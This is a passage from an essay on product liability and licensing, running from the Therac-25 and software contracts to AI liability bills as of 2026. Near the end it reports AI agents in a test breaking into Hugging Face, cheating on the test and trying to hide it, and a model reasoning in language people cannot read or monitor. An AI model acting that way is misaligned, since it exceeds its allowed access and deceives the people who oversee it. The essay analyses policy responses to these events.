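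A law could require the firm to insure against the full $1 billion. The premium would have to be at least $10 million a year without the safety system and $5 million with it, so the firm would want the system, provided the insurer could check that it was running. The firm might well be unable to afford either premium and have to close, which would be the right outcome if its work were worth less than the harm it was expected to cause. A rule requiring the system would also work whatever the firm was worth, but the regulator would have to know the system existed and inspect often enough to make sure the firm used it.

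Rich companies can have the same problem if they put a dangerous activity into a small subsidiary, because victims then usually cannot reach the parent company's assets.

### Whether product liability has made products safer

In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued that liability does little good for widely sold products. Companies that make cars or drugs already lose customers when the press reports a danger, and regulators already watch them. Most victims have some insurance. Each dollar that reaches a victim through a lawsuit also costs at least another dollar in legal and administrative expenses. The few statistical studies they found, on small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine, showed no clear gain in safety from liability.

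John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky answered Polinsky and Shavell in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010), objecting that a shortage of studies is not evidence that liability has no effect. Regulators and customers both miss dangers, and lawsuits can force companies to hand over documents about them. Goldberg and Zipursky also thought their argument left out one of the law's main purposes, which is to let an injured person hold the company responsible.

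By Polinsky and Shavell's cost estimate, if product liability suits pay victims $100 million a year, they cost another $100 million to run. The suits must then prevent at least $100 million of harm a year to be worth having on safety grounds alone. That is plausible for a product nobody else is watching, but harder to believe for one that the FDA has already tested and newspapers write about. Polinsky and Shavell limited their main argument to widely watched products like these. But the publicity they point to comes partly from lawsuits, since reporters often learn of a defect from a court case.

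Liability can also keep useful products off the market. In the 1980s a small company called Vitek sold jaw implants coated with Teflon, which broke up inside patients' jaws. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won almost all of the cases, but defending them cost far more than it had earned from the sales. DuPont and other suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

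In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2022) used this shock in a difference-in-differences study and found a large drop in medical implant innovation, but no significant effect on patents for the polymers themselves. Congress protected the suppliers from most such suits in 1998. The suits were an indirect effect of the judgment-proof problem, because patients sued a supplier with money once the firm that had designed the implant could not pay.

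The same economists later studied suits against leading makers of medical devices. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026) reported that both the companies being sued and their competitors introduced fewer new products in the categories the suits targeted. Other categories were unaffected, and patenting did not slow. Neither study counted injuries. Some of the missing devices might have helped patients, and others might have failed as Vitek's did, so the results, like Peltzman's count of missing drugs, leave open whether patients were safer.

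### Small aircraft and the 1994 law

American companies sold about 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994. Small planes last for decades, and after a fatal crash the victims' families often sued the manufacturer, even if the plane was over twenty years old. Cessna stopped making piston-engine planes in 1986. Congress responded with the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, which ended most manufacturer liability for a small plane once it was 18 years old. Each new part has its own 18-year period, and people hurt on the ground can still sue.

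*Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) argues that liability made flying more dangerous. Manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, and sales of new planes fell by 90%. Owners kept flying old planes, and Nelson and Drews estimated that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25–35% in 1981–2000. Higher prices also led more people to fly homebuilt planes, which crash more often.

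The mechanism is plausible and resembles Wildavsky's worry about keeping older technology in use. The size of the effect depends on how much of the drop in sales was due to liability. Very high interest rates, a recession and a large stock of used planes from the 1970s could also have reduced sales in the early 1980s. If other causes explain half of the drop, liability raised the accident rate by only about 12–18%.

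*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) examines how pilots and owners reacted when the manufacturer was no longer liable. A change in liability normally affects both the product and the people who use it. But the manufacturers had built these planes long before the 1994 law and could not redesign them, so any change in accidents had to come mainly from the users. The 18-year limit also let Helland and Tabarrok compare planes of different ages before and after the law.

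They found that the end of the manufacturer's liability reduced the probability of an accident by about 13.6%. Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), Tabarrok's own summary, attributes much of the reduction to modest changes in how much and how people flew. Owners retired older planes, made fewer night flights, filed more flight plans and wore seat belts more often. Coal miners, by contrast, took more risks under workers' compensation, which increased their protection.

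Part of the 13.6% comes from flights that didn't take place, so the value of those flights was lost along with the risk of a crash. Passengers, who don't control the plane, now have less chance of compensation because the pilot may have few assets. The result also can't show whether liability had led manufacturers to design safer new planes. It is good evidence for the narrower claim that liability can backfire where the user has most of the control over accidents. That describes pilots, who decide whether to fly at night, but not hospital patients, who have no control over the software in a radiation machine.

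### Why software mostly escaped

Software companies have long used contracts to limit their liability. A typical licence provides the program "as is" and limits damages to the price. In 1993 the construction company M. A. Mortenson used bidding software from Timberline, and a bug made its bid $1.95 million too low. Timberline already knew about the bug and had sent a corrected version to some customers. In 2000 Washington's Supreme Court nevertheless upheld the licence, which limited Mortenson's claim to the fee it had paid.

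American courts seldom let a contract block a consumer's claim for physical injury, but most software failures cause people to lose money, data or time. The economic loss rule also protects companies in these cases, because a victim who has lost only money can't sue for a defective product and has to rely on the contract. Traynor established the rule for California in 1965, two years after *Greenman*, in a case about a truck that bounced so badly that its owner lost business. He reasoned that a manufacturer can't foresee every customer's business plans, and that the two sides can agree on a price that reflects who bears that risk.

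The two protections together leave large losses with customers. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines estimated its losses at about $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that its contract capped liability in the single-digit millions. In May 2025, a Georgia judge allowed Delta to pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass, which are among the few ways around such a cap.

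Courts have also doubted whether code is a product. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms ate a poisonous one and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court ruled that the ideas in a book are not a product, so the publisher was not strictly liable. It contrasted the book with aircraft navigation charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested, in a remark that was not part of the ruling, that software that fails to do its job might be like the charts. The 1998 restatement defines a product as something tangible but lets courts extend the definition to other items when the comparison is close enough.

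Product liability law is easier to apply to software inside a machine, because the machine is plainly a product. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million over a Toyota Camry that had sped out of control and killed a passenger, after experts testified that flaws in the throttle software could have caused the acceleration. Two years earlier, NASA engineers had found no electronic cause for such cases, so the verdict may have been wrong about the car. It still shows that a jury can hold a manufacturer liable for its code.

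Even where code counts as a product, it is unclear what kind of defect a bug is. A bug departs from what the programmer meant to write, like a manufacturing defect, but it is in every copy, like a design defect. If a court treats it as a manufacturing defect, the company pays no matter how careful it was. If the court treats it as a design defect, the victim has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer.

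Shavell's conditions don't give a single answer for software either. The company knows its code much better than an inspector could, which favours liability. But if a bug costs two million people $15 each, the total harm is $30 million, and nobody will hire a lawyer over $15. Customers can sometimes sue as a group, though many licences require each customer to go to arbitration alone.

### The Therac-25

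The best-documented case of software killing patients is the Therac-25, a radiation machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government. It could treat patients with a beam of electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target, which absorbed most of the energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into place. If the strong beam came on without the target in place, it would hit the patient directly.

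AECL's earlier radiation therapy machines had separate electrical circuits and mechanical locks to prevent overdoses. For the Therac-25, AECL removed most of these safeguards and relied on software instead, much of it reused from the earlier machines. The FDA allowed the Therac-25 onto the market because it was similar enough to older machines. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the six known overdoses in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

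| Date | Place | What happened to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | Severe hip damage; died of cancer in November |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Burns and a minor lasting disability |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Died five months later |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Died three weeks later |
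| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | Died in April |

The woman in Marietta told the technician that the machine had burned her, and the technician said this was impossible. When the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could have misfired in this way, the company said no. The patient sued, and the parties later settled.

In Hamilton the machine stopped and displayed a message that it had delivered no dose. The operator pressed a key to continue, as staff often did, and the same thing happened four more times. The patient probably received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a normal treatment. AECL could not reproduce the fault. It guessed that a switch on the turntable had failed, changed how the machine checked the switch, and announced that the change made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. When the Yakima hospital asked about its first patient's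 burns, AECL answered that the machine could not have caused them.

At Tyler, the operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected it and started the treatment. The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and indicated that the dose had been too low. She pressed the key to continue. The camera and intercom were not working that day, so she could not see or hear the patient. He had felt a jolt and was trying to get up when the second beam hit his arm. AECL's engineers again found nothing wrong, and the company told the hospital that no other patients had been overdosed.

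Three weeks later the same operator saw the same message with another patient. This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with her until they could reproduce the error, which depended on typing speed. After the operator chose a mode, the machine spent about eight seconds setting its magnets. If she corrected the mode during that time, the turntable moved to the position for electrons while the beam stayed at X-ray strength. People who typed slowly on this machine, including AECL's engineers, never saw the fault.

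AECL first responded by telling hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor key and tape over the contacts. The FDA declared the machine defective in May 1986 and asked for a proper plan to fix it, but hospitals went on using it while the company and the agency argued over the details. The last overdose, in Yakima, came from a different bug. A counter in the software returned to zero on every 256th pass, and when it did, the machine skipped its check of the turntable. In February 1987 the FDA and its Canadian counterpart recommended that hospitals stop using the machine. AECL then added independent hardware that could shut off the beam.

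The older Therac-20 had the same typing bug, but its separate protective circuits blew a fuse instead of letting the beam through, so the bug was a nuisance to hospitals and hurt nobody. Like a guard on a saw, the circuits protected patients without anyone having to know what could go wrong.

Product liability covered the Therac-25, since nobody doubted that the machine was a product, and the victims' suits ended in settlements. Liability failed to prevent the later accidents because AECL did not believe the early reports and no hospital knew about the other hospitals' reports. A duty to report every suspected overdose to one public body might have linked the cases in 1985. The FDA already required manufacturers to report serious injuries, but AECL denied that its machine was the cause, and hospitals had no such duty until a 1990 law.

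Testing for bugs is only part of the lesson for software in general. Leveson and Turner thought the Therac-25 accidents were fairly unusual in involving coding errors. In most accidents with computers, the program does what its designers asked for, but they did not account for a situation that later arose. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, no official body investigated the Therac-25, so the details of how AECL developed and tested its software remain incomplete. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that where designers still use hardware backups, software often controls them, which defeats much of their purpose.

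### Licensing software engineers

Governments can also respond to unsafe software by licensing the people who write it. In June 1998 Texas became the first state to recognise software engineering as a branch of engineering that requires a licence. No examination in the subject existed, so the state at first licensed people based on long experience.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computing professionals, studied licensing and opposed it. One of its task forces, which included Leveson, looked at software on which lives depend. The ACM's main objection was that there was no agreed body of knowledge that would show whether a person could write reliable software. The general engineering examination tested subjects such as thermodynamics, which have little to do with programming. A licence would therefore assure the public of an ability that the licensing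 process could not measure. The computer scientist David Parnas disagreed, arguing that no engineering licence guarantees good work, but that a minimum standard still protects the public from people who have never learned the basics.

The same objection would have applied to medical licences in 1840, when the mainstream theory was wrong. Parnas's answer is stronger if the basics are sound. By 1998 programmers did know some basics that AECL had neglected, including independent checks, documentation and testing of the whole system.

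The national council that writes engineering examinations introduced one for software in 2013 and ended it after April 2019. By then 81 people had taken it, in a country with well over a million software developers. Hardly anyone needed the licence, because states generally exempt engineers who work for a manufacturer, on the grounds that the company is responsible for the product, and most programmers avoided calling themselves engineers when dealing with the public. Stigler's theory does not explain this episode well, since the organised profession opposed a rule that might have kept out competitors. But programmers were already well paid, and companies wanted to hire as many as they could.

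### Europe's new liability law

The European Union regulates the product and holds its maker liable, but does not license programmers. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and removes several obstacles to liability that have protected software companies. It applies to products first put on the market after December 8, 2026, so the 1985 law still covers older ones.

| Obstacle for a victim | Position under the directive |
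|---|---|
| Doubt whether code is a product | Software is a product, including software that runs in the cloud |
| Contract terms that exclude liability | They have no effect against the injured person |
| Economic loss rule | Purely financial loss is still excluded, but lost private data counts |
| Proving a defect in complex code | Courts can order disclosure and, in some cases, presume a defect |

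Product liability in the European Union does not depend on fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider its security against hackers and any ability to learn after sale. Information does not count as a product, so the author of an inaccurate mushroom guide would still not be liable, even if he sold it as an e-book. Free software that volunteers develop outside any business is also exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for defects in the software.

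Updates change how long the liability lasts. In the past, a carmaker could usually defend itself by showing that a defect arose after it sold the car. A software company that can still send updates can't use this defence if the fault lies in an update, or in its failure to provide an update needed for safety.

The victim normally has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. A court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the victim needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut each presumption. These rules would have helped the Therac-25's first patient, who was seriously burned and could not examine the code.

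The directive does much less for businesses. A family that loses its photographs because of a faulty update can claim the cost of recovering them, unless it has a backup, but a shop can't claim for lost accounts because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. Delta's losses in 2024 would not have qualified either.

Companies can also still defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Member states can remove this defence, and Finland's draft law does so, according to Inside Privacy (2026). In August 2026, only Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted national laws to carry out the directive, though eight other countries had published bills. Germany's parliament has since passed its version, the first full revision of German product liability law since 1989. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*,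 expects that courts will have to decide when a software error justifies compensation.

The judgment-proof problem remains because the directive does not oblige software companies to carry insurance. A small developer whose program causes a disaster can still pay only what it has. Member states may set up funds for victims of insolvent companies. If the maker is outside the EU, victims can turn to its importer or representative there, but a small importer may also be unable to pay in full. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 that would have gone further, but withdrew it in 2025, and the European Parliament is split over reviving it, according to Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026).

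The EU has paired this liability law with a safety rule, the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024. From December 11, 2027, makers of connected devices and software will have to design them securely and fix weaknesses after sale, and some sensitive products will need an outside assessment first. Under the liability law, if a product breaks a safety requirement and the victim suffers the kind of harm the requirement was meant to prevent, a court will presume that the product was defective. This combination is close to the joint use of rules and liability that Shavell recommended.

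One part of the Cyber Resilience Act already applies. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and weaknesses that attackers are exploiting. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) gives the deadlines: a warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72, and a final report later. Hospitals lacked this sort of central reporting in 1985, but the requirement covers security problems, not ordinary bugs like the Therac-25's.

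The costs may fall hardest on small developers. Tsai's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) quotes a post complaining that they will have to supply free security updates for at least five years, and the period starts again with each sale. A large company can spread the cost of maintaining an old version over millions of customers, but a one-person firm may stop selling in Europe to avoid that cost.

### American policy since 2023

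In its March 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy, the Biden administration proposed moving liability onto companies that sell insecure software. It wanted Congress to stop companies with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract and to set a higher standard of care for software in high-risk uses. Companies that followed secure development practices would get a safe harbour protecting them from suits. Schwartzstein and Shleifer defend safety standards on similar grounds.

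Congress did not pass such a law. The administration instead used the government's purchasing power, and from 2024 required companies selling software to federal agencies to attest that they had developed it securely. It also asked companies to sign a voluntary pledge to make their products more secure. In June 2025 President Trump cancelled plans to tighten the attestations, and in January 2026 the White House budget office dropped the general requirement and let each agency decide what to ask for.

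Medical devices are the main exception. Since 2023 a company that wants to sell a new internet-connected device has had to give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses, and the agency can refuse an application that lacks one. For most other software, an American who suffers a loss still depends on the contract, unless the program injured someone or damaged other property.

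## Licensing and liability for AI, 2023–2026

American software companies have mostly escaped both licensing and liability, and the companies that build AI models started with the same freedom. Since 2023 legislators have proposed two kinds of law to change this. One would require companies to pass tests or get permission before they use or release their strongest models. The other would make it easier for injured people to sue. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but by early December 2026 Congress had passed neither kind of law.

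### Drug and nuclear regulators as models

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, senators and witnesses suggested the FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, as models for a new AI agency. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called the NRC "a great analogy". Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, later published a plan for a new agency, licences and heavier liability for AI developers.

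Mangu-Ward (2024), in *We Absolutely Do Not Need an FDA for AI*, objected that a few companies with a huge head start would help write the rules and then benefit from them. She also quoted Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who pointed out that America went through the digital revolution without a national software bureau. That precedent is better evidence about innovation than about safety, because most early software could lose people money but could not injure them. The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine was an exception, and its software errors contributed to fatal overdoses.

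The nuclear precedent supports licensing less than Altman's remark suggests. The first reactor whose builder applied to the NRC after it opened in 1975 did not start up until 2023, and the country kept burning coal. Markandya and Wilkinson estimated in 2007 that coal power in Europe killed about 25 people per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, and that nuclear power killed fewer than 0.1. If licensing kept reactors from replacing coal plants, it probably caused far more deaths than it prevented. But licensing was only part of the cause, since demand for electricity also grew more slowly than utilities had expected.

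A licence for AI could do similar harm, for example by delaying a model that finds security flaws in hospital software. The amount of harm would depend on which uses of a new model the licence held back.

### Outside tests and a waiting period

Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published a plan for federal legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on November 30, 2026 (Amodei, 2026). He rejects a pause in AI development as neither feasible nor desirable. He wants a law that requires risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators who work inside each company with access like an employee's. The law would also limit how fast AI can improve AI and slow the development of the strongest models. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new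 model to develop the next one, and that the government could block training or releases.

The plan is closer to the drug law of 1938 than to a medical licence. That law let a company sell a drug if the FDA did not reject it in time.

Anthropic has begun a shorter wait of its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model in research meant to make future models more capable. It can still use the model for safety research, so the delay shouldn't hold back safer technology as much as a ban on release would. The two kinds of research are hard to separate, though, because making a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful.

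The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks 14 days is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that AI is six model generations away from a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days, the length Amodei wants in law, would total 12 to 18 months.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". In September he had asked why companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, also find the companies' request for regulation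 remarkable, and write that most businesses have fought limits on competition since capitalism began. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggests that the companies may be asking for regulation because they want to block new competitors.

Industries have often asked for rules, as doctors did with licensing and many employers did with workers' compensation. Stricter licensing usually spared doctors already in practice, but Amodei's waiting period would apply to every new frontier model, including Anthropic's own. Slower companies could use the time to catch up.

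The audits are more likely to favour large companies. If they cost $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 40% for one that earns $50 million. An exemption for small developers would therefore be a good test of whether the law protects the public or the leading companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that the race between companies is dangerous and notes that Anthropic is currently winning it, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Even a self-interested campaign can produce a useful rule, as the doctors' campaign to regulate midwives seems to have done.

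The history of the railroads provides an answer to Sacks's question about permission. A company that fitted safe couplers gained little until the others did too, and an AI company that waits alone falls behind those that don't. Anthropic chose 14 days for itself but wants at least 60 for everyone, as one would expect if competition limits how careful a company will be on its own. The same reasoning creates a difficulty for Amodei, because the 1970 Act kept states from competing for industry with weak safety rules, but no American law can bind China. Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, made this objection at a hearing in September 2026. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so heavily, would let AI agents operate unchecked.

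The Trump administration has relied on voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, AI executives signed an accord at the White House that calls for "layers of controls and audits", and Trump described it as "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). In December the White House said six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. An accord avoids OSHA's early mistake of turning trade groups' advice into law, but companies can ignore an accord, as they could ignore the voluntary workplace standards before 1970.

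In September, senators were negotiating a stronger draft law that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, as the 1970 Act did for workplaces. Leaving states free to set their own rules would also let researchers compare states, as they have with medical licensing and workers' compensation.

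In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI's effects will largely depend on how fast people and organisations change, and that society's resilience is the most neglected defence. This resembles Wildavsky's view of risk, but they also urge reform of public institutions, so they aren't arguing for leaving AI alone. A failed attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, shows what resilience can mean in practice. An AI system directed the attacker to the utility's control network and tried thousands of passwords, but the utility had replaced its default ones.

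### Suits over chatbots

Megan Garcia sued Google and the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to a Character.AI chatbot, died by suicide in February 2024. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, said she was not prepared to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech at that stage, and let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in the conversations. A court had similarly distinguished a product from the ideas in a book when it rejected the claim over the mushroom encyclopedia. In January 2026 both companies agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

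In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI responded in November 2025 that he had broken its terms of use and got around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI's response resembles the contributory negligence defence that protected nineteenth-century employers. That defence is weaker today because California courts generally reduce a careless victim's damages instead of rejecting the claim. A misuse that the company could not have foreseen can still defeat the claim.

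Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has sued OpenAI and Altman over ChatGPT. He accuses OpenAI of facilitating a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The case was undecided in September 2026, when Calvert (2026) predicted in *Why Regulate Chatbots?* that it would give other plaintiffs a model to follow, whatever the outcome. Uthmeier also wants a state law that would fine companies whose chatbots play a role in crimes and require those companies to pay the victims, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*.

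A woman has filed a separate federal suit over the shooting. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A chatbot company can see more of a customer's plans than a gun shop can, because the conversation passes through its computers. But a duty to warn would require it to monitor private conversations, and most alarms would be false. If one user in a million were planning an attack, a monitor that caught all of them but also flagged one innocent user in a thousand would send the police about 1,000 false reports for each real one.

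### Liability bills

The lawsuits so far rely on general law that courts have had to stretch to cover AI, which leaves liability uncertain. Several bills would set a definite standard.

| Proposal | When the company pays | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Senate) | Careless design, poor warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defective and unreasonably dangerous product | Senate Judiciary Committee received it in September 2025 |
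| Hawley–Murphy bill (Senate) | Reckless design, where an AI agent hacks someone | Senators announced it in September 2026 |
| A5607 (New Jersey) | A chatbot injures a user, even if the company took all reasonable care | Assembly Appropriations Committee received it in October 2026 |
| A5090 (New Jersey) | A platform fails to prevent certain harms, unless it made reasonable efforts | In committee since May 2026 |

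The AI LEAD Act, sponsored by Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products. The Transparency Coalition, a supporter quoted in one of the sponsors' press releases, cites as precedent 120 years of product liability and consumer protection law covering everything from car brakes to aspirin. Strict liability for defective products is only about half that old. Federal safety rules also cover car brakes and aspirin, so both examples support using rules and liability together more than they support liability alone.

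The U.S. Senate bill *S. 2937* (2025) mostly follows ordinary product liability law. Someone who sues for careless design must usually show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. A separate clause makes the developer strictly liable for a defective product, but it is unclear whether the alternative-design test applies there too. If it doesn't, victims would have a much easier claim under that clause. Courts could infer a defect from the kind of accident that occurred, which would help people who can't examine the model. Contract terms that unreasonably limit liability would have no effect.

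The bill also lets victims recover from the deployer, the business that used the AI, if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The deployer can then claim the money back from the developer, but a claim against a bankrupt company is worth little. This risk could lead hospitals and shops to choose their suppliers carefully or to avoid small developers altogether, much as DuPont stopped selling materials for implants after Vitek failed.

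A law firm's alert on the legal site Mondaq, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, raises the objection that the bill would unfairly cover harm that happened before it became law. Liability for past conduct can compensate victims but can't make that conduct safer. The bill was still in committee in mid-2026 and will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

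The Senate returned to the subject after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, describes testimony from Chris Painter, president of METR, which evaluates AI models. OpenAI had started about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test, and roughly 700 of them took part in the break-in. The agents also cheated on the test and spent days trying to conceal it. A campaign group has sued to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other companies' systems without permission. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit" but accepts that the breach was serious.

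Hawley summed up his proposal at the hearing as "if you break it, you pay for it". That describes strict liability, but his bill with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, would make developers liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, so a merely careless company would owe nothing under the bill. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the senators that existing negligence and product liability law might already apply. He recommended strict liability where AI agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure.

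New Jersey's A5607 would go furthest. It would create a duty to ensure that chatbots do "not cause injury to a user" (Giella 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). Read literally, this is broader than product liability, which requires a defect. But it mentions only users, so it might not help the victims of a shooting. An Assembly committee approved the bill 5–1, with one abstention, on October 19, 2026. It still needs approval from another committee, both chambers and the governor.

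Amodei prefers a negligence standard, under which companies pay when they fail to take reasonable care. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says that obeying safety rules should not protect a company from lawsuits and that liability alone is not enough. Negligence has the same weakness here as it did on the railroads, where courts judged employers by customs the employers themselves had set. Because only a few companies build the strongest AI models, their own practices could become the legal standard unless outside rules set a higher one.

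### How far the comparison with factories and doctors holds

People can argue about OSHA's record because workplace deaths are counted, but nobody has a comparable count for AI. About 49,000 Americans die by suicide each year, so if chatbots contributed to 200 of those deaths, the total would change by 0.4%, less than it often varies from year to year. Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, warned at the September hearing that companies may never report many incidents with AI agents. An opponent of regulation can fairly reply that without a way to measure the harm, nobody can show that a rule reduces it. That is a good reason to start with a duty to report incidents, much as federal railroad accident statistics came before the coupler law.

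Factory rules also dealt with hazards that everyone understood. A guard works because a saw blade is dangerous in the same way every day. AI agents, unlike saw blades or cotton dust, have already tried to disguise what they did in a test. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, told senators that researchers had seen a model reason in language that people could not fully understand. Opponents of detailed rules see this as a reason to rely on liability, as Crawford would have done for factories, and leave companies to look for the hazards. But some hazards are already known. After the Hugging Face break-in, agents escaping from a test are a "recognized" hazard in the sense of the 1970 Act, and a general duty to prevent recognized hazards doesn't require a regulator to predict the next one.

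Medical licensing worked best once doctors knew which treatments worked. AI developers don't yet have comparable knowledge, and Hobbhahn said that researchers had no reliable technical way to monitor models whose reasoning people can't read. A licence for AI developers might therefore certify the wrong knowledge, as a doctor's licence did in 1840. This is the strongest argument against the 2023 licensing plan. The argument is weaker against tests of particular models, because a tester can find out whether an agent breaks out of a locked system without knowing why it does. Such tests can more easily show that a model is dangerous than that it is safe.

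The pace of change makes written standards harder to maintain. OSHA took nine years to put its benzene limit into lasting effect, and AI companies may release several generations of models in that time. Ross Barnes, a consultant who supports the New Jersey bill, warns legislators not to write today's technology into law, because "the capability moves every quarter". Rules that name a technique will be obsolete before they take effect, as opponents claim all rules will be. The 1893 railroad act avoided this problem by requiring automatic couplers without naming a design. Requirements for waiting periods or incident reports don't depend on how a model works either.

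Factory workers and patients had some dealings with the people who endangered them. A worker could ask for higher pay or quit, and Friedman's case against licensing depended on willing patients. Hugging Face had not agreed to OpenAI's test, and the people a chatbot user attacks may never have used a chatbot. A company's customers have little reason to punish it for harming strangers, so its reputation protects those strangers less. Defenders of liability answer that courts have always dealt with harm to strangers, as when a driver hits a pedestrian. That works if the victim can identify who caused the harm, which is easier with a car than with an anonymous AI agent. A victim who has lost only money may also have no claim.

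Even the richest AI companies would be judgment-proof for the largest accidents, meaning they could not pay the full damages. If a company worth $500 billion helped cause a disaster that killed a million people, the loss would be $10 trillion at $10 million per life, and the company could pay at most 5% of it. Opponents of new rules can reply that such a disaster is speculative and that owners with $500 billion to lose already have a strong reason to be careful. They do have that reason, but their potential loss is only 5% of the harm.

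Nuclear power had the same problem, so in 1957 Congress added an insurance requirement to reactor licensing. Under later amendments, operators must also contribute to a shared fund if an accident at any plant exceeds that cover. The law caps the industry's total payments, at roughly $16 billion in recent years. The insurance and the fund ensure that victims will get some money, but operators don't pay for damage above the cap, so their incentive to prevent the worst accidents comes mainly from licensing and inspections. Of the AI bills, the AI LEAD Act comes closest to dealing with the problem because it lets victims seek compensation from the deployer, but few deployers could pay for a disaster that had bankrupted the developer.
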